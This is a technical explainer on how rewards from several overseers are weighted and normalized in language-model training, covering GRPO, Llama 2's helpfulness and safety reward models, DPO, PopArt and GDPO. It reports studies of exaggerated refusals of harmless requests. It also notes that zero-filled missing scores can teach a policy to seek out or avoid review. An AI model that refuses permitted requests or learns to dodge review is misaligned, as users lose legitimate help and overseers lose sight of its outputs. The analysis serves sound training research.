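| Weight of B | A's influence to B's, raw sum | A's influence to B's, GRPO |
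|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 : 1 | 13.7 : 1 |
| 10 | 1 : 1 | 9.1 : 1 |
| 100 | 1 : 10 | 9.0 : 1 |

Even with a very large weight, B can outweigh A only on the tenth of the prompts that B scores. To give B more influence under GRPO, a developer has to include more of those prompts. If those prompts made up half of each batch, a weight of 1 would reduce A's lead to 2.4:1.

Sampling also helps when some prompts matter far more than others. Suppose 1% of prompts involve decisions with stakes 100 times as high as the rest. If rewards are simply summed, these prompts account for about half of the total reward at stake, but most small batches contain none of them and a few contain an enormous reward. A developer can instead draw half of each batch from the high-stakes prompts, which makes them 50 times as common, and divide their rewards by 50, from 100 to 2. Ordinary prompts become about half as common,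 so the developer raises their rewards from 1 to 1.98 to compensate. Each kind of prompt contributes as much as before, and the rewards now have similar sizes.

GRPO would remove the difference in stakes, because its normalization cancels any multiplier on a prompt's rewards. A developer who wants high-stakes prompts to count for more must sample them more often or multiply the advantages after normalization. Neither approach adds information, so if a dangerous situation has occurred only three times, repeating those examples teaches the policy little about how a fourth might differ.

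When B scores only some of the responses to a prompt, training code often fills in the missing scores with zero, which treats the lack of a score as a judgement. For example, if B scores from 1 to 10 and has scored two of four responses, the other two get a score lower than any B could give.

| Response | B's score | Departure from average, missing counted as 0 | Departure from average, missing left out |
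|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +4.25 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | +1.25 | −1.5 |
| 3 | none | −2.75 | 0 |
| 4 | none | −2.75 | 0 |

If missing scores count as zero, response 2 is rewarded only because B scored it, even though B likes it less than response 1. The policy would learn to write responses that B tends to review. If B gave penalties from −10 to 0, a missing score would count as the best possible score, and the policy would learn to avoid review. Leaving missing scores out avoids both problems. When B scores none of the responses to a prompt, the choice between counting zeros and leaving them out doesn't affect a group average, but it does affect an average or standard deviation taken across the whole batch.

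Feedback on a few prompts can be enough when its effect carries over to the rest. Cheng and colleagues had answers for only 800 of about 8,000 problems in their more successful runs, which used the minimum. Checks on those problems prevented the collapse into empty responses that otherwise began at step 270. The habit of giving empty responses was much the same on every problem, so discouraging it on a tenth of them was apparently enough.

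It is less certain how much the checks improved accuracy. The table gives the average over five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with process rewards alone, *Stop Summation* reports an average of 49.3%, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%, so 48.3% is used here.

| Model | Process rewards alone | Answer checks on every problem | Process rewards, with checks on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
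| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The combination did best on all three models, by 2 to 5 percentage points. The largest gain came almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Average accuracy on the other four benchmarks rose by 0.6 points.

### Rare events

An overseer that scores every response may still rarely find anything to flag. Suppose B flags dangerous content, which appears in 1% of responses. About 92% of groups of eight responses then contain none (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). B gives every response in those groups the same score, so the policy learns nothing about dangerous content from them, and A alone determines the update.

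When B does flag a response, the size of the push depends on which responses the developer compares it with. If a share $p$ of the scores are flags, a flagged response lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. One flag in a group of eight has $p = 1/8$, which gives 2.6. Across a large batch in which 1% of responses have flags, the same response lies 9.9 standard deviations away.

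| Share of responses flagged | Groups of eight with no flag | One flag, standardized within its group | One flag, standardized across a large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 92% | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 2.6 | 31.6 |

These figures apply when the developer standardizes B's scores on their own. If the scores are standardized within a group, the push from each flag stays the same as the behaviour becomes rarer, so B's total influence falls. Standardizing across a batch makes each push larger as flags become rarer, which keeps B influential but makes false flags more damaging. For example, if only one response in 1,000 is dangerous and the check wrongly flags nine others, each of the ten flags produces a push of 9.9, and nine of those pushes punish acceptable responses.

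The rarity of dangerous responses doesn't automatically favour A. Even if A likes them, it can reward them only when the policy writes one, which is also when B can penalize them, so a raw sum includes both effects at once. A's advantage comes from the other 92% of groups. If A favours detailed, confident answers, the updates from those groups may also make dangerous detail more likely, because the same parameters produce both. B can't counter that change until the policy writes a dangerous response.

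Developers can make the event more common by sampling prompts that tend to provoke it. With a flag rate of 10% on such prompts, the share of groups with no flag drops from 92% to 43%. But developers need to know which prompts are risky, and behaviour that nobody has thought to provoke will stay rare in training.

### Shares of pooled labels

Frequency can also matter before the policy's training starts. When several overseers label comparisons for one reward model, an overseer who supplies more labels has more influence on its scores. If A supplies a share $q$ of the labels for a comparison, the share of labels that favour response 1 is

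$$P = q\,P_A + (1-q)\,P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities that each overseer favours it. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a score gap of $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$.

The table assumes that A favours response 1 with a probability of 90%. Positive gaps mean that response 1 scores higher.

| A's share of the labels | Gap if B favours response 2 with 90% probability | Gap if B favours response 2 with 99% probability |
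|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.18 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 1.52 | 1.46 |

When A gives three quarters of the labels, it wins whether B is fairly sure or almost certain. A label records only which response the annotator chose, so B can't make up for its small share with stronger preferences. If each overseer had a separate reward model, A's would score response 1 higher by 2.20 points and B's, at 99% certainty, would score response 2 higher by 4.60, so B would win an equally weighted sum. Pooling labels and adding scores can therefore favour different responses from the same set of labels.

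A developer can offset unequal numbers of labels by weighting them in the training loss. If A supplies 90,000 labels and B supplies 10,000, giving each of B's labels a weight of 9 gives both overseers the same total weight. But any mistakes in B's labels also count nine times as much, and the reward model still has only 10,000 examples from which to learn what B wants.

Label share matters less when the overseers label different kinds of prompt, because the reward model can learn to apply a different standard to each. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, because refusals are often rejected in helpfulness comparisons but preferred in harmlessness ones.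 Models trained on a mixture did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. This effect of size may explain why the small reward model that Zeng and colleagues trained on a plain mixture barely beat chance on harmlessness. Meta later varied the amount of safety data used to tune the Llama 2 chat model itself.

When the reward model can't tell whose standard applies, the labels act like votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the resulting scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect gives each option credit for every rival a voter places below it. The proof is short if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of labels that favour response $i$ over $j$, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss,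 the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of response $i$. Adding $\sigma(r_i - r_i) = 1/2$ to both sides turns the left-hand side into the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score.

This can make the majority's first choice lose. Suppose A supplies 60% of the labels and always ranks three responses 1, 2, 3, while B supplies 40% and always ranks them 2, 3, 1.

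| Response | Labels favouring it over each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% over 2, 60% over 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 40% over 1, 100% over 3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40% over 1, 0% over 2 | 0.4 |

Response 2 gets the highest score, although most labels favour response 1 over it. If A provides a share $q$ of the labels, response 1 has a count of $2q$ and response 2 has $2 - q$, so A needs more than two thirds of the labels for its favourite to score highest. Without response 3 in the comparisons, A would need only more than half. How much influence an overseer gets from a given share of the labels therefore depends on which responses the developer asks people to compare.

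Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that divides annotators then gets a wide distribution, whereas an ordinary reward model would give it a middling score.

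## Llama 2's separate helpfulness and safety reward models

In 2023 Meta released the Llama 2 language models, along with a version tuned for conversation. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat version with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The paper gives the exact rule that combined the two scores, so readers can check how scale, spread and coverage work in a real system. Meta has since changed its method.

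### Two sets of comparisons

Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose the better one. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). Helpfulness and safety were separate tasks with separate instructions. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safer response. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

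Each safety comparison also had a label showing which responses were safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of the comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. Meta excluded every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Removing these contradictory labels should widen the safety model's score gaps between safe and unsafe responses, by the earlier arithmetic for inconsistent labels.

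Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models because Bai and colleagues had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict. A single model would also have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones.

Each reward model still learned from some of the other's data. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, combined with equal parts of Meta's safety comparisons and open-source data. The safety model was trained on 90% safety data, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for comparing two safe responses.

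### How the losses shaped the scores

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss uses only the annotator's choice. Meta added a margin $m$ that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

With a margin, the gap between the scores must be larger before the loss becomes small. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, and all annotators give their choice the same rating. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20. The table shows the two sets of margins Meta tested and the gap that minimizes the loss in this example.

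| Rating | Small margin | Resulting gap | Large margin | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3.10 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2.78 | 2 | 4.08 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 2.48 | 1 | 3.10 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The large margin more than doubles the score gap for the strongest preferences, even though the annotators' choices are the same. If a developer added these scores to another overseer's, the large margin would increase the reward model's influence.

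Accuracy improved much less. Adding the large margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs where one response was rated significantly better, and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average. Touvron and colleagues also found that margins pushed the scores toward two extremes. They warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes and suggested more work on calibrating rewards.

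For the safety model, Meta tested an auxiliary loss that taught it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Average accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. The second gain matters because Meta later compared individual safety scores with a fixed threshold. A loss based only on comparisons leaves the zero point arbitrary, and labels for individual responses help give a score such as 0.15 a fixed meaning.

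### Accuracy on each other's test sets

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model scored the preferred response higher.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta safety, negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
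| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Meta helpfulness, negligibly better or unsure | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

The averages on Meta's own test sets are low because many pairs were nearly tied. GPT-4, which Meta asked to choose the better response, reached 58.6% on the helpfulness set and 58.1% on the safety set.

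The helpfulness model scored only 1.7 percentage points below the safety model on Meta's safety test, while the safety model scored 7 points below the helpfulness model on helpfulness. The training data probably explain the difference, since the helpfulness model was trained on a substantial amount of safety data and the safety model on little helpfulness data.

Touvron and colleagues suggest that each model did best on its own test because the two objectives conflict and may confuse a model trained on both. They give no results for a single reward model trained equally on both, so their experiments don't show that two models were necessary. The helpfulness model's results suggest that one model can learn much of both objectives.

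### Tension inside a single reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, made the missing comparison using much smaller models. They trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's preference data, starting from six base models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained each base model on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, with three random seeds for each choice of data.

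They conclude that models trained on both objectives often do worse than specialized ones. Averaged over the tasks they report, accuracy on helpfulness tasks was about one percentage point lower after mixed training than after training on helpfulness alone. On harmlessness tasks, it was about ten points lower than after training on harmlessness alone.

But the specialized models had a serious weakness. XSTest checks for exaggerated caution using some prompts that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The table shows how often each kind of reward model scored the right response higher.

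| Training data | Prompts to refuse | Prompts to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness models nearly always scored a refusal above an answer, and the helpfulness models nearly always did the reverse. Only the mixed models learned much about when each response was appropriate. A developer who trains two specialized reward models therefore needs some other way to decide which one should score the responses to a given prompt.

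Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention: of the comparisons that at least one specialized model got right, the share that the mixed model also got right. It averaged 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. These figures make mixed training look worse than it is. If two specialized models disagree on every pair, one of them is always right, so retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. On many of these tasks, the specialized models disagreed on nearly every pair.

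Even when a mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialized model's. This fits the earlier finding that contradictory labels partly cancel each other out.

To find where the conflict occurs, the researchers identified the neurons (individual units in the network) that were most active on each kind of data. Helpfulness and harmlessness shared many of these neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

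They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialized model into the mixed model. A task scored +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. This suggests that the two objectives use the same neurons in incompatible ways. The evidence from helpfulness tasks was much weaker, with an average of −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

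The experiment tested small reward models and did not use them to train a policy. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled mixed data better, so Meta's 70-billion-parameter models might have shown less conflict.

### The combined reward

Meta had to turn the two scores into one reward. A sigmoid function first converted each reward model's raw score to a number between 0 and 1. Meta had also tagged the prompts that might provoke unsafe responses. With $r_S$ for the safety score and $r_H$ for the helpfulness score, the rule that Touvron and colleagues give is

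$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_S(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } r_S(x,y) < 0.15, \\ r_H(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The safety model therefore judges every response to a tagged prompt, and it takes over on any other prompt when a response looks unsafe. The next step is

$$\tilde R_c = \operatorname{whiten}\big(\operatorname{logit}(R_c)\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

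The logit reverses the sigmoid to recover the raw score. Whitening then shifts and rescales the scores to a standard mean and variance. Finally, Meta subtracted the KL penalty.

Touvron and colleagues say they used whitening to make training more stable and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty. Without whitening, a reward model with larger raw scores would have weakened the penalty, as in the earlier examples. Meta kept retraining its reward models, so a fixed scale would also have made it easier to reuse the same $\beta$.

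Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the two smaller chat models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, which are weak penalties. At the theoretical optimum, an advantage of one whitened unit multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, or $e^{100}$ when $\beta$ is 0.01. In practice, the models stayed much closer to their starting points because Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

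The threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set, meaning that 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that the threshold misses receives its helpfulness score, with no deduction for safety.

The precision could be much lower on ordinary prompts. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold flagged about 5% of its safe responses. If the error rates were the same on prompts where only 1% of responses are unsafe, about 9% of the flagged responses would be unsafe. The true figure is probably higher, because safe responses to ordinary prompts are less likely to look dangerous.

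### Where the two scales meet

Meta's rule never adds a response's helpfulness score to its safety score. It might therefore seem to avoid the problem of one scale overwhelming the other. The formula shows that it avoids only part of the problem. (This analysis, which continues through the discussion of whitening and coverage, is not Meta's.)

On a tagged prompt, every response gets a safety score, so the helpfulness model has no influence, however large its scores are. The safety model has no influence on an untagged prompt if every response scores at least 0.15 for safety. Training compares scores from the two models only on untagged prompts where some responses fall below that threshold and others don't.

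Suppose one response to such a prompt is unsafe, with a safety score of 0.14, and another is safe but unhelpful, with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The combined rule uses these scores, so the unsafe response gets the higher reward. The logits are −1.82 and −2.94, and whitening does not change their order. The two reward models learned their scales from different comparisons, so nothing in training makes a safety score of 0.14 worse than a helpfulness score of 0.05.

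The rule can raise a response's reward when its safety score falls. A response that scores 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.16 for safety gets a reward of 0.05. If its safety score drops to 0.14, its reward rises to 0.14. This may seldom matter, since it requires a response that both reward models score low.

Training strongly rewards making a helpful but unsafe response safer, but only up to the threshold. If the response scores 0.98 for helpfulness, raising its safety score from 0.149 to 0.151 raises its reward from 0.149 to 0.98. Raising the safety score further does not increase the reward.

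Some of Meta's published examples show how much the tag matters. Appendix A.4.1 of the Llama 2 paper plots the safety and helpfulness scores for responses in the safety test set. Some safe responses scored high for safety and low for helpfulness, and some unsafe ones did the opposite. The first two rows in the table are Meta's examples of this conflict. The other rows show how models trained on different amounts of safety data responded to a request for insulting jokes for a comedy roast.

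| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to set up a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Refuses to help sell cars that don't run | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Roast jokes, 1% of the safety data | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Roast jokes, 10% of the safety data | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Declines to write the roast, all of the safety data | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

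The last two columns apply the combined rule before the logit and whitening. The Ponzi scheme response, which Meta considers unsafe, narrowly clears the threshold, so without a tag it would earn almost the highest possible reward. For the roast, declining earns the higher reward if the prompt is tagged, but the jokes, which have a safety score of 0.18, earn more if it isn't.

Because of the threshold, the zero point of the safety scores matters, unlike in a weighted sum. Adding 1 to every raw safety score would move any response that had scored between about 0.06 and 0.15 past the threshold. A new version of the safety model could therefore rank every response as before and still cause more of them to be rewarded by their helpfulness score.

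### Whitening and the share of tagged prompts

Whitening acts on the combined scores, so it rescales both reward models' scores by the same factor, as GRPO does when it normalizes a total. It therefore doesn't give the two models equal influence.

Suppose half the scores in a batch come from each reward model. The safety model's raw scores have a standard deviation of 4, the helpfulness model's have a standard deviation of 1, and both have the same mean. The combined standard deviation is

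$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 1^2}{2}} \approx 2.92.$$

After whitening, the spreads are 1.37 and 0.34, still in a ratio of 4 to 1. If they reflect differences between responses to the same prompt, updates will tend to be four times as large on tagged prompts as on untagged ones. The KL penalty will also be relatively stronger on untagged prompts, where the rewards differ less.

The tags largely determine the safety model's coverage. If a share $t$ of the prompts have tags, and the threshold flags a share $f$ of the responses to the others, the safety model supplies

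$$t + (1-t)f$$

of the rewards. With 10% of prompts tagged and 1% of the other responses flagged, that is 10.9%. Touvron and colleagues do not report the share of tagged prompts used for PPO, so the safety model's actual coverage is unknown.

Under this rule, a reward model used on few prompts can still have a large influence on training if its scores vary widely. With 10% of prompts tagged, the two models would have roughly equal influence if safety scores varied nine times as much as helpfulness scores. GRPO would prevent this by standardizing rewards separately for each prompt, but Meta's whitening keeps the difference in variation.

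Meta used PPO only in the last part of the process. For the first four of five versions of the chat model, it relied on rejection sampling, in which the model generated several responses to each prompt and was trained to imitate the one a reward model scored highest. When one reward model ranks all the responses to a prompt, multiplying its scores by any positive number doesn't change which response ranks first. Each prompt also contributes only one response to the training data, however far its score exceeds the others. The mix of prompts then matters much more than the scale of the scores.

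### More safety data and more refusals

Touvron and colleagues tested how the amount of safety data affected the chat model. They held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on each mixture for two passes through the data, then scored the results with their own helpfulness and safety reward models.

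As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, and the researchers suggest it held steady because they already had enough helpfulness data. Even when all the safety data was included, it made up only about a tenth of the examples, so an overseer with a small share of the data can have a large effect on the prompts it covers.

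This experiment tested the data mixture rather than the combined reward, since the researchers used their supervised fine-tuning recipe. In a separate comparison closer to the PPO setting, Meta compared two intermediate chat models, one trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage and one without. The adversarial prompts raised safety scores and left the distribution of helpfulness scores about the same. Meta again used its own reward models for scoring, so these results aren't independent evidence that users would find the two chat models equally helpful.

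Unnecessary refusals also increased, which the average scores did not show. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on responses from the six models. On the ordinary helpfulness test set, false refusals rose with the amount of safety data but remained very rare, ranging from 0.006% (one response) to 0.05% (eight responses). On 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they looked dangerous, the rate ranged from 15% (about 32 refusals) to 27% (57). The model refused one request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it took "crack" to mean the drug.

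The safety model's scores can encourage refusals of harmless requests. When someone asked what a dessert called "sex in a pan" tastes like, the model trained without safety data described it, wrongly, as a Thai dish. The model trained on half the safety data refused to answer and called the question inappropriate. The description scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness, while the refusal scored 0.89 and 0.09. Meta's combined rule would favour the refusal if the prompt had a safety tag and the description if it didn't. Tagging a harmless prompt can therefore lead training to reward a refusal that the safety model wrongly scored higher.

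It is hard to say how much the combined reward contributed to the released model's caution, because Meta also trained for safety in other ways. In one method, the model answered adversarial prompts with an added instruction to be safe, then learned to give similar answers without the instruction. Meta kept one of these answers only if the safety model scored it above the original answer, and didn't use the helpfulness model's score in that choice. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes went too far and that users might find the model overly cautious.

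### What Llama 3 changed

For its next generation of models, Meta replaced PPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better.

DPO follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Rearranging that formula gives the reward as

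$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two of them. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

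The loss doesn't include a reward model's score, so there are no scores to whiten and no threshold for switching between two reward models. If several overseers choose the preferred responses, their influence depends mainly on how many pairs each one supplies and how often they disagree, as it does when their labels are pooled to train a reward model.

The way a developer selects pairs can still favour one overseer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes keeping only the pairs in which annotators rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". If one overseer usually has strong preferences and another has mild ones, this filter removes more of the second overseer's pairs. The effect could grow as a model improves. As responses got better during Llama 2's development, annotators rated a sharply larger share of pairs as negligibly better or unsure.

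Llama 3 still used reward models to select training data. For each prompt, the model typically generated between 10 and 30 responses, and a reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning. Meta also filtered its training data using a reward model's score and a quality rating from an earlier version of Llama 3, two measures that often disagreed. It kept an example if the reward model placed it in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it the highest possible rating. Because the filter used only the ranking of the reward model's scores, their scale gave the reward model no extra influence. But neither measure could exclude an example that the other rated highly, so the same rule would be risky if one of the measures were for safety.

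## Normalizing each overseer's reward separately

If a developer puts every overseer's scores on a common scale before adding them, scale and spread no longer determine which overseer has the most influence. Researchers first worked out how to do this for agents that play video games, where a point in one game may be worth a thousand in another.

### PopArt

In Pong each point is worth 1, while in Ms. Pac-Man eating a ghost can earn 1,600. DQN, an early game-playing agent, handled such differences by clipping every reward to the range −1 to 1. Clipping kept the updates manageable but changed the objective. A ghost earned no more than a food pellet, so the agent learned to collect rewards often, regardless of their size.

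To avoid clipping, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed a method called PopArt. The agent learns to predict its return, which is the discounted total of the rewards still to come. A neural network produces a normalized prediction $n(s)$ for each situation $s$, and two running statistics convert it into points:

$$v(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu.$$

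When a new return $G$ arrives, PopArt takes three steps:

1. It updates the running mean, $\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta G$, and the running mean of the squares, $\nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta G^2$. The new spread is $\sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$.
2. It changes the weights and bias of the network's last layer to $w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}w$ and $b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$, so that every prediction in points stays the same.
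3. It trains $n(s)$ toward the normalized return, $(G - \mu')/\sigma'$.

Without the second step, new statistics would spoil what the network had already learned. Suppose $\mu$ is 10, $\sigma$ is 5 and the network outputs 0.4 for some situation, which means 12 points. If both statistics rise to 20, the same output would mean 28 points. The second step changes the output to −0.4, which still means 12.

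Updating the statistics first also limits the damage from a sudden huge reward, because the reward increases the spread it is then divided by. The normalized return is never further from zero than $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, which is about 100 when $\beta$ is 0.0001.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games. With PopArt instead of reward clipping, the agent did at least as well on 32 of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt ghosts. It did worse on some games because it now pursued large rewards that lowered its score in the long run.

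Since each game had its own agent, the games did not compete with each other. They did in the next experiment, where Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one policy on all 57 games. They gave each game $i$ its own value prediction and its own statistics. The policy update multiplies the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability by

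$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s) = \frac{G - v_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

The mean cancels, so normalization affects the policy only by dividing by the game's spread. The table gives the median score across the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. IMPALA is the same agent without PopArt.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

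With unclipped rewards, the agent without PopArt learned nothing on at least half the games. PopArt also helped with clipped rewards, because games with frequent rewards still produce larger returns than games with rare ones. An agent with separate value predictions for each game but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the improvement came from the normalization.

In these experiments, each game supplied the only reward for its own episodes. Further problems arise when several overseers score the same response, because their scores are combined into a single advantage.

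### Standardizing before adding

For language models, the simplest version of the idea uses the group of responses that GRPO already samples for each prompt. MO-GRPO, the method of Ichihara and colleagues, standardizes each overseer's scores within the group and then adds them:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i(x,y_g) - \operatorname{mean}(r_i)}{\operatorname{std}(r_i)}.$$

When each overseer's rewards are normalized separately, multiplying all of one overseer's scores by 10, or adding 90 to them, doesn't change the normalized rewards. In the translation experiments, this normalization stopped readability from dominating accuracy.

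The paper's Theorem 2 gives the correlation between each overseer's scores and the advantage. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between overseers $i$ and $j$. Every standardized score has a variance of 1, so the covariance of overseer $i$'s standardized scores with the sum is $1 + \sum_{j \neq i}\rho_{ij}$. The variance of the sum is $K$ plus the correlations of all ordered pairs. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives

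$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{1 + \sum_{j\neq i}\rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{K + \sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq j}\rho_{jl}}}.$$

For $K$ uncorrelated overseers, this correlation is $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 with two overseers and 0.50 with four. The overseers with spreads of 1 and 5 would both have a correlation of 0.71, whereas their correlations with GRPO's advantage were 0.20 and 0.98. Like Theorem 1, the formula holds for a real group when the correlations are calculated within that group.

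With two overseers, the formula simplifies to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ for both, which is never negative, so the update cannot work against either of them. With three overseers, the correlation can be negative. For example, if A and B are uncorrelated and C has a correlation of −0.6 with each, C's correlation with the advantage is −0.26.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), at the chip maker NVIDIA, independently described almost the same method in *GDPO*. GDPO standardizes each overseer's scores within the group, multiplies them by the nominal weights and adds them. It then standardizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts. Each group's sums already average zero, so this last step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. That preserves the balance between overseers and keeps the updates from growing as a developer adds overseers. Otherwise, four uncorrelated overseers would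 produce advantages with twice the spread of a single overseer's. Without the batch step, some of the researchers' training runs failed to converge.

### Different rewards, same advantage

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to fix a loss of information in GRPO, which is a different problem from one overseer dominating another. Their example has two responses and two checks that each return 0 or 1. The table shows the second response's advantage, and the first response's advantage has the same size but the opposite sign.

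| First response | Second response | Totals | Summed normalization | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both checks | Passes one | 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Passes one check | Passes both | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fails both checks | Passes both | 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

(The researchers divide by $n-1$ when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by $n$, as in the other examples here, would give 1 and 2 instead of 0.71 and 1.41.)

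Summed normalization gives a response that wins on both checks the same advantage as a response that wins on one. Neither check dominates, since both have the same scale and contribute equally when both distinguish the responses. But GRPO loses information about how strong the combined evidence is compared with other prompts. In this example, dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore that information, giving an advantage of 0.5 for winning on one check and 1 for winning on both.

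Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce in larger groups, and GDPO produces many more than GRPO with or without the division. One of their examples does not work, however. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first check and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's are also all zero, contrary to what Liu and colleagues claim, because the two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites.

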